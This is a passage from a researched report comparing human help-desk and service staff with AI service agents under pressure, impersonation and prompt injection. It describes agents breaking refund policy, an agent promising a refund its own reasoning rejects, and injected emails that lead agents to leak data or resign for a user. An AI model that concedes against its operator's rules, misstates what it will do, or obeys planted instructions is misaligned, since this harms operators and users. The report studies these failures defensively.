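Frontline workers in Leo and Russell-Bennett's interviews also named a good relationship with the customer as a reason to bend rules. Hashemi Rad and colleagues similarly attribute their result to trust and rapport. Conversation length alone did not explain it, because conversations of similar length without the legitimate request produced fewer failures (39.9% against 57.2% for the two agents they compared). Sending the agent the full policy again just before the forbidden request made no real difference, which suggests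 that the agent had not simply lost track of the rules.

"Trust" may still be too strong a word, because a model may just be more likely to complete a request after completing an earlier one. The researchers also had GPT-5.6-SOL write new instructions and records for the two-part conversations, so the forbidden requests were not identical in the two versions of the test.

An AI agent's tendency to help can cost money even when customers apply no pressure. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* gave its agents a goodwill budget for each case and recorded when they first offered money. Qwen3-32B did so in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed less than a fifth of the relevant information. GPT-4o mini did so in 63%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro waited longer but still made its first offer within two replies in 79% of conversations.

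These payments were within the agents' authority, so they were not strictly concessions. The researchers think the agents used money as an easy way to close the complaint. This resembles a clerk paying to end an argument, but here the customer had barely started arguing. Perhaps the models had learned from customer service examples that an apology usually comes with a voucher.

Most agents offered more when the problem was more serious. When the researchers gave them the customer's whole story at the start, the agents handled complaints better and spent moderately more. An operator therefore should not expect to save money just by making an agent ask more questions before it offers anything, although the payments may go to more suitable cases.

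### Anger and threats

In experiments by Glikson and colleagues, anger made some people pay more and others pay less. No experiment has tested AI service agents as directly, but several tests are nearly as direct.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* varied how assertive and how warm the simulated customers were. Agents could become too accommodating with highly aggressive customers and lose sight of a suitable solution. They tended to wait for passive customers to lead. The benchmark has no human comparison group, so we do not know whether trained staff would have done better.

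In the retail scenarios, Hashemi Rad and colleagues changed the customer's tone from polite to commanding while keeping the facts the same. Mistral-Large-3's failure rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the effect varied between models. The customers gave orders without being abusive, so the test did not cover anger. The researchers suggest that a model trained to follow instructions may respond to a command because it reads like an instruction. If so, a blunt customer could gain an advantage without intimidating the agent.

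*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark focused mainly on emotion. Its 580 tasks cover ten areas of service, and its simulated customers express anger, fear, disgust, sadness or enjoyment. Policy violations were common even among the stronger models. Violation rates reached about 67% under some emotional conditions in telehealth and about 91% in telecom.

Those figures don't measure what customers gain by being angry. A violation could be an action the agent took without the customer's confirmation, which gives the customer nothing extra. Every simulated customer expressed some emotion, so there was no neutral customer for comparison. The researchers also chose each emotion to suit the task, so angry and cheerful customers brought different problems. A better test would give the agent angry and neutral versions of the same request and compare what it pays out.

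Singh and colleagues found that agents asked more follow-up questions when their replies were empathetic, but did not consistently complete more tasks. Sympathy from an AI agent can apparently lengthen a conversation without helping to solve the customer's problem.

A threat gives an agent a reason to concede even if the agent itself has nothing to lose, because the threat may be against its employer. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested this with two AI agents arranging a meeting for the people they represented. In the coercion runs, one agent could put a damaging review on the permanent professional record of the person the other agent represented. The threatening agent was not allowed to give up its preferred time or argue its case.

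In 44.7% of these runs, the agents reached no deal within the eight-turn limit. That share was 83% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target. In the runs that ended in a deal, the targeted agent presumably gave in, though the proposed time may sometimes have suited it anyway. With more turns, more agents might have given in. The situation resembles that of a clerk who pays an angry customer to protect the company from bad reviews, although a meeting was at stake here rather than a refund.

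### Promising a refund and paying it

When a clerk at a counter agrees to a refund, the customer normally gets the money. An AI agent's actions may not match its words, because it writes to the customer in one step and calls the refund tool in another.

In a conversation from *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a customer refuses to send photos of the problem and insists on a refund. The model writes in its reasoning that it cannot authorize compensation without evidence, but it tells the customer that it will go ahead with the refund request. In its next message, it promises to start the refund immediately. If no payment followed, the operator would have to honor the promise or explain why it won't.

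Pai and Xian point out that, conversely, an agent can sound cautious while making an unsafe transfer, and that an AI judge that reads only the conversation may miss this. They plan to check the agents' actions automatically, but the results they have reported so far rely on such a judge.

How to read any rate in this field depends on whether it measures what agents say or what they do. Zhang's agents had no tools, so the 56% for airline support measures how often an agent went along with the customer in words. Nakash and colleagues' 42.5% measures completed actions, so the two numbers are not comparable even though both concern airlines. A banking test described in *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) checks both words and actions. An agent fails if it pays a refund above the limit or sends a forbidden message. The test separately records when an agent withholds a refund that the customer is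 due, so an agent cannot get a good result by refusing everyone.

When a customer wants information, the assistant concedes simply by disclosing it, and no second step is needed. This was the main risk in *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable* (2026), in which Leal set up 24 models as banking assistants and attacked them with automated prompts. Some of the prompts sought confidential details, such as how the bank weighs a customer's payment history. Every model failed at least some of the tests, with attack success rates ranging from 1% to over 64% depending on the model. The most effective kinds of attack succeeded more than 30% of the time on average. Some assistants said they could not help and then disclosed the information.

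Leal's employer, TELUS Digital, later repeated the exercise on a larger scale. ISE Magazine's *TELUS Digital Releases 2026 GenAI Safety Benchmark Covering 34 Leading AI Models* reports more than 620,000 tests, with failure rates from 1.3% to 93%. TELUS Digital describes models that declined a request and then offered related context or resources, and CMOtech UK reports that the company counted these replies as failures. Counting them as failures makes sense if the extra material helps a fraudster, but a human clerk who refuses a request and then suggests something related is often doing the job well. The highest rates may therefore overstate how much these models gave away.

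### Similar behavior, possibly different causes

AI agents and clerks both sometimes give way to authority, friendliness and a convincing story, but not necessarily for the same reasons.

Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on language models, but they suggest two likely sources. Models learn from huge amounts of human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favors and are lenient with members of their own group. Developers then train models further on ratings from people, who tend to favor replies that seem polite and cooperative. Either process could make a model as obliging as a clerk without making it worry, as a clerk might, about complaints or a customer making a scene.

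At least one trick in Zhang's results would fool few clerks. A customer can get a model to carry out a forbidden instruction by splitting it into pieces and asking the model to reassemble it. This works because the customer's words and the operator's instructions both reach the model as text, and it can follow the wrong one.

It is harder to say whether distress plays a part. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports experiments in which users repeatedly rejected a model's answers. The average score for expressed frustration in Google's Gemma 27B model rose from 1.5 to 5.5 between the first and eighth turns. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations contained strongly negative language. The figure was below 1% for every model tested outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

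These experiments did not measure concessions, so we can't tell whether a frustrated model is more likely to give in to pressure. But models from several other families gave in during the retail scenarios. If those models express as little distress as most of the ones in the frustration experiments, an agent can give in without appearing distressed. Distressed language alone would not prove that a model feels anything, since it could have learned that language from people too.

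The best remedy depends on why an employee or agent pays. Glikson and colleagues advise managers to make employees feel protected from angry customers, which makes sense if employees pay because they feel threatened. If an agent pays because its training rewarded agreeable replies, an operator would do better to change the training. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* provides some evidence that this can work. After further training on well-handled complaints, the small model Qwen3-8B cut its average goodwill offer from $86 to $45, while the share of customers who accepted a resolution rose from 79% to 96%.

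Causes are also easier to investigate in AI agents than in people. An operator can run the same conversation thousands of times and change one sentence, whereas a clerk will remember a complaint they have already heard. A researcher could make the comparison missing from Glikson and colleagues' last study by telling only half of a set of identical AI agents that customers cannot harm them, then checking whether angry customers get more from the other half.

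## How impostors get help desks to act

A help-desk worker often has to find out who is calling before applying any rule, while a clerk facing an angry customer usually knows who the customer is and which rule applies. An impostor can calmly ask the help desk for something ordinary, such as a new password, in someone else's name.

### Why a help desk is exposed

People normally prove who they are to a computer system with something they know, such as a password, or something they have, such as a phone that receives a code. Many contact a help desk because they have lost one of these. The worker then has to accept other proof, which is usually weaker or slower to obtain.

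An impostor who doesn't have the password can give the same explanation as an honest caller who has forgotten it. Honest callers also forget the answers to security questions, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence of an impostor than it seems.

An employee whom the help desk wrongly refuses cannot work and will complain at once, but the victim of an impostor is not on the phone and may not find out for hours. Most callers are presumably honest, so a worker who skips the identity check will nearly always help the right person and may never learn from experience that the habit is dangerous.

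### Fifty calls to phone companies

A SIM card links a phone number to a device. When a card fails, the customer asks the phone company to move the number to a new card, which is called a SIM swap. An impostor who gets the company to do this receives the victim's calls and texts, including the login codes that many websites send.

*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) measured how well five US carriers guarded against impostors requesting SIM swaps. The Princeton researchers registered ten prepaid accounts with each carrier and used them for at least a week. Between May and July 2019, research assistants called customer service about each account and asked for a SIM swap.

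Every caller followed the same script, saying that the SIM card seemed faulty and that they had a new one to try. The callers knew only the customer's name and phone number at the start. When a worker asked a question they could not answer, they claimed to have forgotten or gave a wrong answer. They did not plead, threaten or ask for a supervisor, so the study tested the carriers' checks with hardly any pressure on the staff.

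The callers got the number moved in 39 of the 50 calls.

| Carrier | Successful swaps out of 10 | Proof the worker accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | None |
| US Mobile | 3 | None |

Staff at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon mostly seem to have done what their employers wanted. They asked for the account's PIN first, but this gave customers little protection. If the caller didn't know the PIN, staff moved on to easier questions and accepted one right answer, however many wrong ones had come before it.

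The easier questions were about recent calls or the last payment. Lee and colleagues showed that an outsider could obtain or even influence both kinds of record without passing any check. On four occasions, workers at these carriers also accepted details of incoming calls, though they typically asked about outgoing ones. They appeared to have discretion to do so.

Tracfone and US Mobile asked only questions that the callers could not answer, so every call to them should have failed. Nine succeeded because staff made the swap without getting a correct answer. Some workers forgot to ask for proof at all and could still change the account, so the researchers concluded that the carriers' back-end systems did not enforce the check. These two carriers still had fewer successful swaps than the other three, but their questions relied heavily on personal details that a better-prepared impostor could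 have looked up.

Some workers helped the caller pass the identity check. One at AT&T revealed the months of the last payment and the account's activation, let the caller guess the day several times, and said whether each guess was getting closer. The researchers list eight instances at US Mobile in which staff disclosed some or all of the billing address, part of the email address, or both. The workers offered these details as hints and said the caller would pass after remembering the rest.

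A worker who gives hints has probably already decided that the caller is genuine and has forgotten the right answer. The wish to help, which leads store clerks to bend refund rules, seems to motivate these workers too. A worker can only give a hint if the answer is on the screen. Lee and colleagues recommend hiding customer information from staff until the caller has passed the check.

The study is from 2019, and carriers may have changed their procedures since. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers. The results also apply only to prepaid accounts. The researchers saw tentative signs of stronger checks on ordinary monthly accounts, but they tried only three. A real impostor could have done things the research assistants did not, such as faking the phone number shown on the worker's screen or asking for a manager, so Lee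 and colleagues treat their success rates as a lower bound.

Customers could do little to protect themselves. The researchers opened one more account with each of the five carriers and asked for extra safeguards against SIM swaps, but none of the carriers had any to add.

For more than a decade, federal rules had forbidden phone carriers to use readily available biographical information to verify a caller's identity before releasing call records. Those rules concerned records of past calls, whereas someone who takes over a number receives the new calls.

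To the carrier's staff, a SIM swap is a routine repair, and they may not realize that it can put money at risk in a bank account they know nothing about. Lee and colleagues also examined 145 websites that use phone numbers to identify people. On 17 of them, someone who controlled the number could take over an account without knowing the password. Nine of the 17 companies left the flaw in place after the researchers reported it.

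### The Clorox lawsuit

In July 2025 Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, sued Cognizant, which had run Clorox's employee help desk for over a decade. The Record describes Clorox's allegations in *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*.

According to the suit, someone posing as a Clorox employee called the help desk several times on August 11, 2023. A worker reset the employee's passwords and, more than once, the multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity required after a password. The help desk also changed the phone number that received the text codes. Clorox says that nobody verified the caller's identity at any point, and that the impostor later used the same approach to take over the account of a second employee, who worked in IT security.

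Clorox says it had given the help desk a procedure for such calls and updated it in January 2023. Workers were to direct callers to a tool called MyID, which verified employees and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, workers were to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. The help desk also had to email the employee and the manager about the reset. Clorox alleges that the worker did none of this.

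MyID was a much stronger safeguard than the fallback, because the worker would not have had to judge the caller. The fallback relied on usernames and managers' names, which many people in a company know, so an impostor who had prepared for the call might have given both correctly. The emails could not have prevented the first reset, but they might have led the real employee to raise the alarm before the later ones.

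Clorox says it noticed the intrusion after three hours. It took its systems offline, paused manufacturing and went back to processing orders by hand. It puts the damage at $380 million and says it spent $49 million of its own on repairs, while insurers have paid it about $100 million.

Cognizant denies responsibility. It told Reuters that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", that it had performed these reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity (Reuters, in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*, 2025). It told The Record that Clorox's own security system was inept.

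Both companies could be partly right. A worker may have skipped the procedure, and Clorox may have built a system in which one such lapse could shut down production. The suit includes partial transcripts of three calls, which could show whether the worker asked for proof on them. They would reveal less about how Cognizant trained its staff, or how often the help desk had skipped the procedure before without anything going wrong.

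*Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of its suit against Cognizant go ahead. Clorox had also sued for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith and gross negligence, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*.

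How much Cognizant might owe could depend most on whether its alleged failures amounted to gross negligence rather than ordinary carelessness. The law firm Hunton explains in *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* that Clorox's 2013 contract with Cognizant capped damages but made exceptions for gross negligence and for duties concerning data. The court declined to strike the $380 million claim at this early stage, but it did not decide whether Clorox's account of the calls is true.

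### Orders from an unknown doctor

In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling, careful professionals did what a stranger on the phone asked, so carelessness may not be the only reason help-desk workers skip a check. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the experiment and the research that followed.

A man calling himself Dr. Smith phoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital, none of whom had met him. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug, twice the maximum daily dose on its label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules barred nurses from giving medication on a phone order, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before it reached the patient.

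Of the 22 nurses, 21 went to give the drug. Only one questioned who Dr. Smith was.

Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. These were different people, mostly students, with no hurried doctor on the phone, so their answers are hard to compare precisely with what the nurses who took the call did. Still, a company that asks its help-desk staff whether they would reset a password for a stranger should not trust the answers much.

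In interviews, about half of the nurses who had obeyed said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by phone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Because the nurses were used to breaking the rule against phone orders for genuine doctors, an order by phone gave them little reason for suspicion. Help-desk workers who often reset passwords without a check would likewise have little reason to suspect an impostor who calls to ask for a reset.

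Rank and Jacobson got a very different result in 1977, when only 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give an overdose ordered by a caller. The caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, and the drug was Valium, which was familiar to them. The nurses were also free to consult colleagues.

Three things had changed since Hofling's experiment, so the result cannot show which one made the difference. A known doctor's name should have made the caller more convincing, which suggests that knowing the drug or talking to colleagues mattered more. But nurses may also find it easier to question a doctor they know.

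Having colleagues nearby does not always stop staff from following a wrong order. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, a senior doctor secretly working with the researchers gave 48 pediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and 24 followed it. Teams were more likely to do so when the doctor behaved more hierarchically and the members challenged each other poorly. *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* reports that nurses typically checked doctors' orders, often in pairs, but sometimes skipped this precaution on busy wards.

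Rank and Jacobson's nurses could recognize that the order itself was dangerous because they knew what too much Valium does. A help-desk worker usually cannot detect an impostor from the request, because an impostor's password reset looks exactly like an employee's. The worker therefore needs evidence about the caller, and cannot rely on experience with the task as the nurses may have done.

### What a voice can prove

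Help desks have long relied on workers to notice when a caller sounds wrong. Imber (2026), in *Your Service Desk Agents Can’t Out-Talk an AI*, argues that AI voice imitation has undermined this defense. Imber works for Specops Software, which sells identity checks to help desks and would benefit if companies agreed. But the defense can fail even without AI. The research assistants in the SIM-swap study used their own voices and still succeeded in most of their calls.

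Impostors also pose as the help desk. *The call that comes from your own IT desk* (Heaton, 2026) summarizes an analysis by Google's Threat Intelligence Group of a gang that calls employees on their personal phones, claims to be from IT and captures their logins. The caller ID can show the real help desk's number. Google traced 141.65 bitcoin, then worth about $10.7 million, to addresses linked to the gang between January and May 2026. By July the gang was focusing on private equity firms, law firms and credit rating agencies.

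*IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) reports on similar calls in September 2026, which led to data theft and extortion. In October, *Hackers bury inboxes in spam then show up on Microsoft Teams* (Markovic, 2026) described impostors who offered IT support to people whose inboxes had just filled with spam. Because the spam is a real problem for the victims, the offer of help is easy to believe.

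In these attacks, the employee has no good way to tell who is calling. Whichever side of the call the impostor is on, the victim relies on a voice, a displayed number and a story, all of which the impostor controls.

### What each check can fix

In a **call-back**, the worker hangs up and dials a number already in the company's records. An impostor can fake the number on the worker's screen but normally can't answer the real employee's phone. Employees can protect themselves from a fake help desk the same way, by hanging up and calling the real one, as Heaton recommends. Hofling's nurses could have called the psychiatry department and asked for Dr. Smith.

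A call-back confirms a caller's identity only if the number on file reaches the real employee. If the help desk changes that number for anyone who asks, as Clorox alleges its help desk did, an impostor can have the next call-back sent to their own phone. A SIM swap has the same effect, so a company that uses call-backs to mobile phones also relies on its employees' phone companies to prevent SIM swaps.

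**A code sent to a registered device** is a good replacement for questions about personal details. Many people may know a customer's address or last payment, but a caller needs access to the right phone or email account to read out the code. Lee and colleagues found that all but one of the carriers already offered at least one secure way to identify customers, such as a PIN or a one-time code, but impostors could avoid it by using weaker alternatives. A carrier that added a better check but kept the old questions as a fallback would gain very little.

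The code doesn't help a customer whose only registered device is broken, which may be why they are calling. Lee and colleagues suggest sending it to a backup number registered in advance, or having the customer log in to the carrier's website or app. They also think customers should be able to block all account changes by phone and require a store visit instead.

An employee who has lost both password and phone may have no device left that can receive a code. The help desk can then contact the employee's manager, using the company directory, and ask whether the request is genuine. The manager may recognize the employee's voice or be able to walk over to their desk. This check is much stronger than the fallback Clorox says it prescribed, which only required the caller to know the manager's name. But it takes longer, and a busy manager may approve requests without looking into them, much as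 nurses on busy wards sometimes skip the second check.

**A system-enforced check.** All of these measures fail if the worker forgets them or decides that this caller does not need them. A system-enforced check is a condition the software requires before an action goes through, whatever the worker decides. For example, the software might refuse to reset a password until the employee enters the correct code. If Clorox's account is accurate, the help desk's software had no such check, since the worker could reset passwords without any sign that MyID had verified the caller.

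Enforcement alone would have stopped the nine SIM swaps at Tracfone and US Mobile, where the callers never gave a correct answer. It would have stopped few if any of the 30 at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, where the callers passed a check that the carrier accepted, so those carriers needed better checks. Lee and colleagues also want better training for staff, but emphasize that training is not enough without technical safeguards. Enforcement also limits what a bribed worker can do.

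A strict condition will also block some honest people, so the company needs another way to help them. Impostors will try to use it too, much as favored applicants used the emergency exception at the Boston Housing Authority. If a worker can override the check for any caller who sounds desperate, the company is relying on the worker's judgment again.

Slowing down the alternative route can make it safer. Lee and colleagues suggest that after a caller fails a check, a carrier could delay the SIM swap by 24 hours and notify the customer by text or email. An honest customer with a broken card might spend another day without a phone, but the real owner of a number under attack would have time to object, even if the impostor had completely convinced the worker.

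Like a spending cap, a system-enforced check also works on an AI service agent if the operator builds it into the software that resets passwords. If the check appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent can skip it, as staff did at Tracfone and US Mobile.

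## Deception of AI support tools

An AI agent that handles password resets has to deal with impostors, just as a human help desk does. In spring 2026, impostors took over Instagram accounts, possibly as many as 20,000, through an AI support tool that Instagram's owner, Meta, had introduced for people who could not log in.

### The Instagram takeovers

Meta (2026) announced its AI support assistant in March. The assistant could carry out some requests itself, including password resets, and typically replied in under five seconds. Meta had also started offering it to people locked out of their accounts, beginning with selected cases in the US and Canada. These users had few alternatives. Recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of messages to an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

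On the last weekend of May, pro-Iranian images appeared on the long-dormant Instagram account of the Obama White House and on the account of a senior US Space Force official. Instructions circulating on Telegram explained how to take over an account by asking Meta's AI assistant to link a new email address to it. The assistant then sent that address a code that allowed a password reset. The request in one video, quoted in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, consists of a few short, polite sentences.

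Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives the company's explanation. The tool could email a reset link to a locked-out user. The system should have compared the address the person gave with the one on file and rejected the request if they differed. Because of a bug in what Meta calls a separate code path, it did not make this check properly, and the link went to whatever address the person supplied.

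According to the entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on April 17 and was discovered on May 31, just over six weeks later. The entry lists 20,225 people affected and gives June 19 as the date for notifying them.

Meta describes its count as an upper bound. It counted users whose password was reset through the tool, who had not turned on two-factor authentication, and whose account an intruder had probably entered. Some of these apparent intruders may have been the account owners, using the tool as Meta intended. The letter makes this point about 37 users in Nebraska, and SecurityWeek applies it to the full 20,225. Some news reports wrote "at least 20,225", which turns Meta's upper bound into a lower bound. If an impostor reset a user's password but two-factor authentication protected the account, the count would leave that user out. According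 to Krebs on Security, the people who posted the Telegram video said their method never worked on accounts with two-factor authentication.

Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem and canceled every reset link the faulty path had produced. It also made all potentially affected users prove their identity before logging in again and told them to choose new passwords. It promised to fix the address check before bringing the tool back, and began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

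Two days after the discovery, more users reported losing access to their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. If Meta had already shut the tool down, some of these users may have been locked out by its new identity check rather than by an impostor.

### A persuaded agent or a missing check

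Many security experts described the breach as an AI agent being talked into something. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to persuade and trick. Experts interviewed for Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* classed the attack as prompt injection. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, Schneier (2026) accepted that Meta had probably blocked this tactic but argued that there are many others and that nobody can block them as a class. He concluded that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job.

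Meta says the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a different piece of software failed to compare two email addresses. By this account, nobody needed to persuade the AI tool. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) also doubted that the attack involved much trickery, writing that it hardly counted as prompt injection. He blamed Meta for connecting its support bot to a system that could take someone through the entire account recovery process.

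Whether the Instagram case counts as "prompt injection" depends partly on the definition. Some authors use the term only for text that a third party plants, and in this case the impostor was the user. But the two accounts also disagree about the cause.

One way to separate them is to imagine Meta replacing the assistant with an ordinary web form that asks for a username and an email address. If the form had passed both to the same faulty software, the impostor would still have received the reset link, even though there was no language model to deceive.

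The published requests support Meta's explanation. To overcome an agent's reluctance, an impostor would need a good story or several attempts at rephrasing the request. The message that 404 Media quotes contains only the false claim that the account belongs to the sender. The code that the assistant sent was no obstacle either, because it verified only that the person could read email at the new address, not that they owned the account.

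Meta has an obvious interest in blaming a bug, though, and its letter doesn't explain what "as intended" means. It could mean that Meta told the assistant to check who was asking and that it did so, or that Meta never gave it this task. The conversation logs would help settle the matter. If the assistant refused some impostors and gave in when they tried again, then persuasion played a part. If it granted every simple request, the missing check explains nearly all of what happened.

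### Whether a human would have noticed

Human workers may once have provided the missing check. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) argues that companies never wrote many of their security rules into software because they could rely on the discretion of whoever handled the request. A support worker who saw a stranger trying to change a celebrity's recovery email would have been suspicious and refused. When a company replaces that worker with an AI agent, the rest of the system still depends on somebody using judgment.

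The "confused deputy" of the title is an old idea in computer security: a program that has permissions its user lacks and uses them on the user's behalf without checking whether the user is entitled to that. The standard example, from 1988, is a compiler (a program that translates code) that was allowed to write to a protected billing file. A user who had no right to change the file could get the compiler to do it. The user did not have to deceive the compiler, because it had no way to check whose request it was carrying out.

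Stack Overflow probably overestimates human workers. At the two phone carriers that did not enforce their identity checks, nearly half the impostors succeeded. A worker might well hesitate over the Obama White House account, but most of the 20,225 accounts presumably belonged to people no support worker would recognize.

Even so, a worker who refuses half of all impostors makes takeovers slower and less certain, and an employee might have wondered why so many people were changing their email addresses. But a software flaw works the same way for everyone who finds it, so attackers can use one set of instructions on Telegram to take over thousands of accounts.

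If impostors persuaded the assistant, it shared a weakness with the help-desk workers who gave callers hints, and Meta could reasonably try to train it to be more suspicious. If the check was missing, we can learn little from the breach about how gullible AI agents are. Stack Overflow's remedy for that case is to have the software confirm that the person is logged in as the account's owner before it changes the recovery address, because nothing typed in the chat can alter the result.

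But people who ask the assistant to recover an account usually can't log in. Meta's planned fix, which compares the email address they give with the one on file, suits these users better, but it doesn't help someone who has also lost access to their email account.

### Instructions planted in text

The Instagram impostors made their requests directly to the assistant. Someone outside the conversation can also deceive an AI agent, because the agent reads emails, web pages and attachments that other people wrote. A customer might send a support agent a document with an instruction among the ordinary text, and the agent might follow it.

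OpenAI argues in a March 2026 essay that these attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Early attackers might simply edit a Wikipedia article to include a direct instruction to any AI model that read it, and models often followed it. Newer models are less likely to do so, so attackers have started to surround the instruction with a believable story.

OpenAI describes a 2025 example, reported by outside researchers, in which the attack was an email that looked like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Most of the email was routine office business, but it also claimed that the recipient's AI assistant had full authorization to send an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. The real purpose was to get those details out of the company. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails for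 information about a new employee process.

The essay does not give the number of trials, and the user's request helped the attacker by telling the assistant to read every relevant source. The 50% is therefore the success rate of one good attack under favorable conditions. But like a phone call from an impostor, the email combines a plausible business purpose, a claim of authority that the reader cannot easily check, and a request that sounds routine.

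One common defense is a filter that scans incoming text and blocks anything malicious. OpenAI says such filters usually miss fully developed attacks because they would have to recognize a lie, often without the necessary facts. For example, nothing in the restructuring email's wording shows that the meeting never happened. Help-desk staff have the same difficulty with a caller whose story is false but ordinary.

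OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human in the agent's position would have, and build those. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will claim that a refund never arrived or threaten harm if they don't get one. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to mislead the worker anyway, so it also installs software that limits how much any customer can receive and flags suspicious emails.

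### Whether this is social engineering

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) had already made a similar comparison, saying that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called the comparison misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a flaw in language models, which cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones. People can learn to recognize scams, but only the developer can repair the model. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least makes it seem acceptable that agents fall for tricks because people do too.

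An example from OpenAI's December post supports The Decoder's claim. The company had trained an AI model to attack its browser agent and find weaknesses. In one test, this model put an email in a user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, treated its instructions as authoritative, and resigned on the user's behalf. A human assistant might believe a false story about a restructuring, but would be very unlikely to resign for their boss because of an emailed instruction. OpenAI says the agent now detects this attack and asks the user what to do.

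*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database carries it out. Programmers solved that problem by sending their own commands and the customer's text to the database separately, so that it never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training it to give priority to the operator's words makes it less likely to obey a stranger's email, but doesn't rule this out.

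Developers mark each piece of text a model receives with a role, such as the user's message or material from a web page. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models can internally misjudge these roles, and that the degree of confusion predicts whether an attack will succeed. A model can treat a web page as if its user had written it, even though the software supplies a reliable label. A clerk who mistakes an impostor for an employee also gets the source of a request wrong, but has no such label to go by.

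If the two kinds of attack exploited the same weakness, a model that resists one should generally resist the other. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested models against social engineering alone and then with prompt injection added. On one of its measures, where a higher score means a more vulnerable agent, four models scored as follows.

| Model | Social engineering alone | With prompt injection added |
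|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| Opus-4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 36.2% | 66.2% |

GPT-5.4 was nearly the best of these four models against social engineering alone and the worst once the researchers added injection. Opus-4.6 became safer, apparently because it recognized the injected text and grew more cautious. The researchers conclude that resisting the two kinds of attack takes independent abilities. Four models are too few to establish full independence, but the scores show that an operator can't judge an agent's resistance to injection from its resistance to social engineering.

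For most models, adding injected instructions to the social engineering attacks also reduced losses. Qwen3-8B's fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891. These attacks worked by raising the stakes step by step, and the injected instructions cut this short, so the agent either paid a small sum quickly or refused. Human con artists also tend to work slowly, as Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan note in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security).

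Schneier and Raghavan take a position between OpenAI's and The Decoder's. They explain why a drive-through worker would not hand over the contents of the cash drawer to a customer who slipped the demand into a cheeseburger order. The worker has a sense of what is normal, remembers who has been trustworthy, knows the procedures, and stops to think when something feels off. Models lack that last reflex in particular, and tend to make the decision themselves when a worker would ask the boss.

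These defenses fail too. Schneier and Raghavan recall a man who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer, and got managers to strip-search employees. They say nobody knows how much of the models' weakness comes from the technology and how much from training. They attribute overconfidence and eagerness to please to training, which developers could change. Mixing trusted commands and untrusted text in one channel is a deeper problem, and they don't know whether anyone can build a language model immune to it.

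"Prompt injection" covers attacks that vary in how closely they resemble tricks that work on people. The restructuring email might have fooled a new employee, while the resignation email depended on a mistake that almost no employee would make. Experience with human staff is therefore more useful for understanding the restructuring email than the resignation email.

### Limiting the damage

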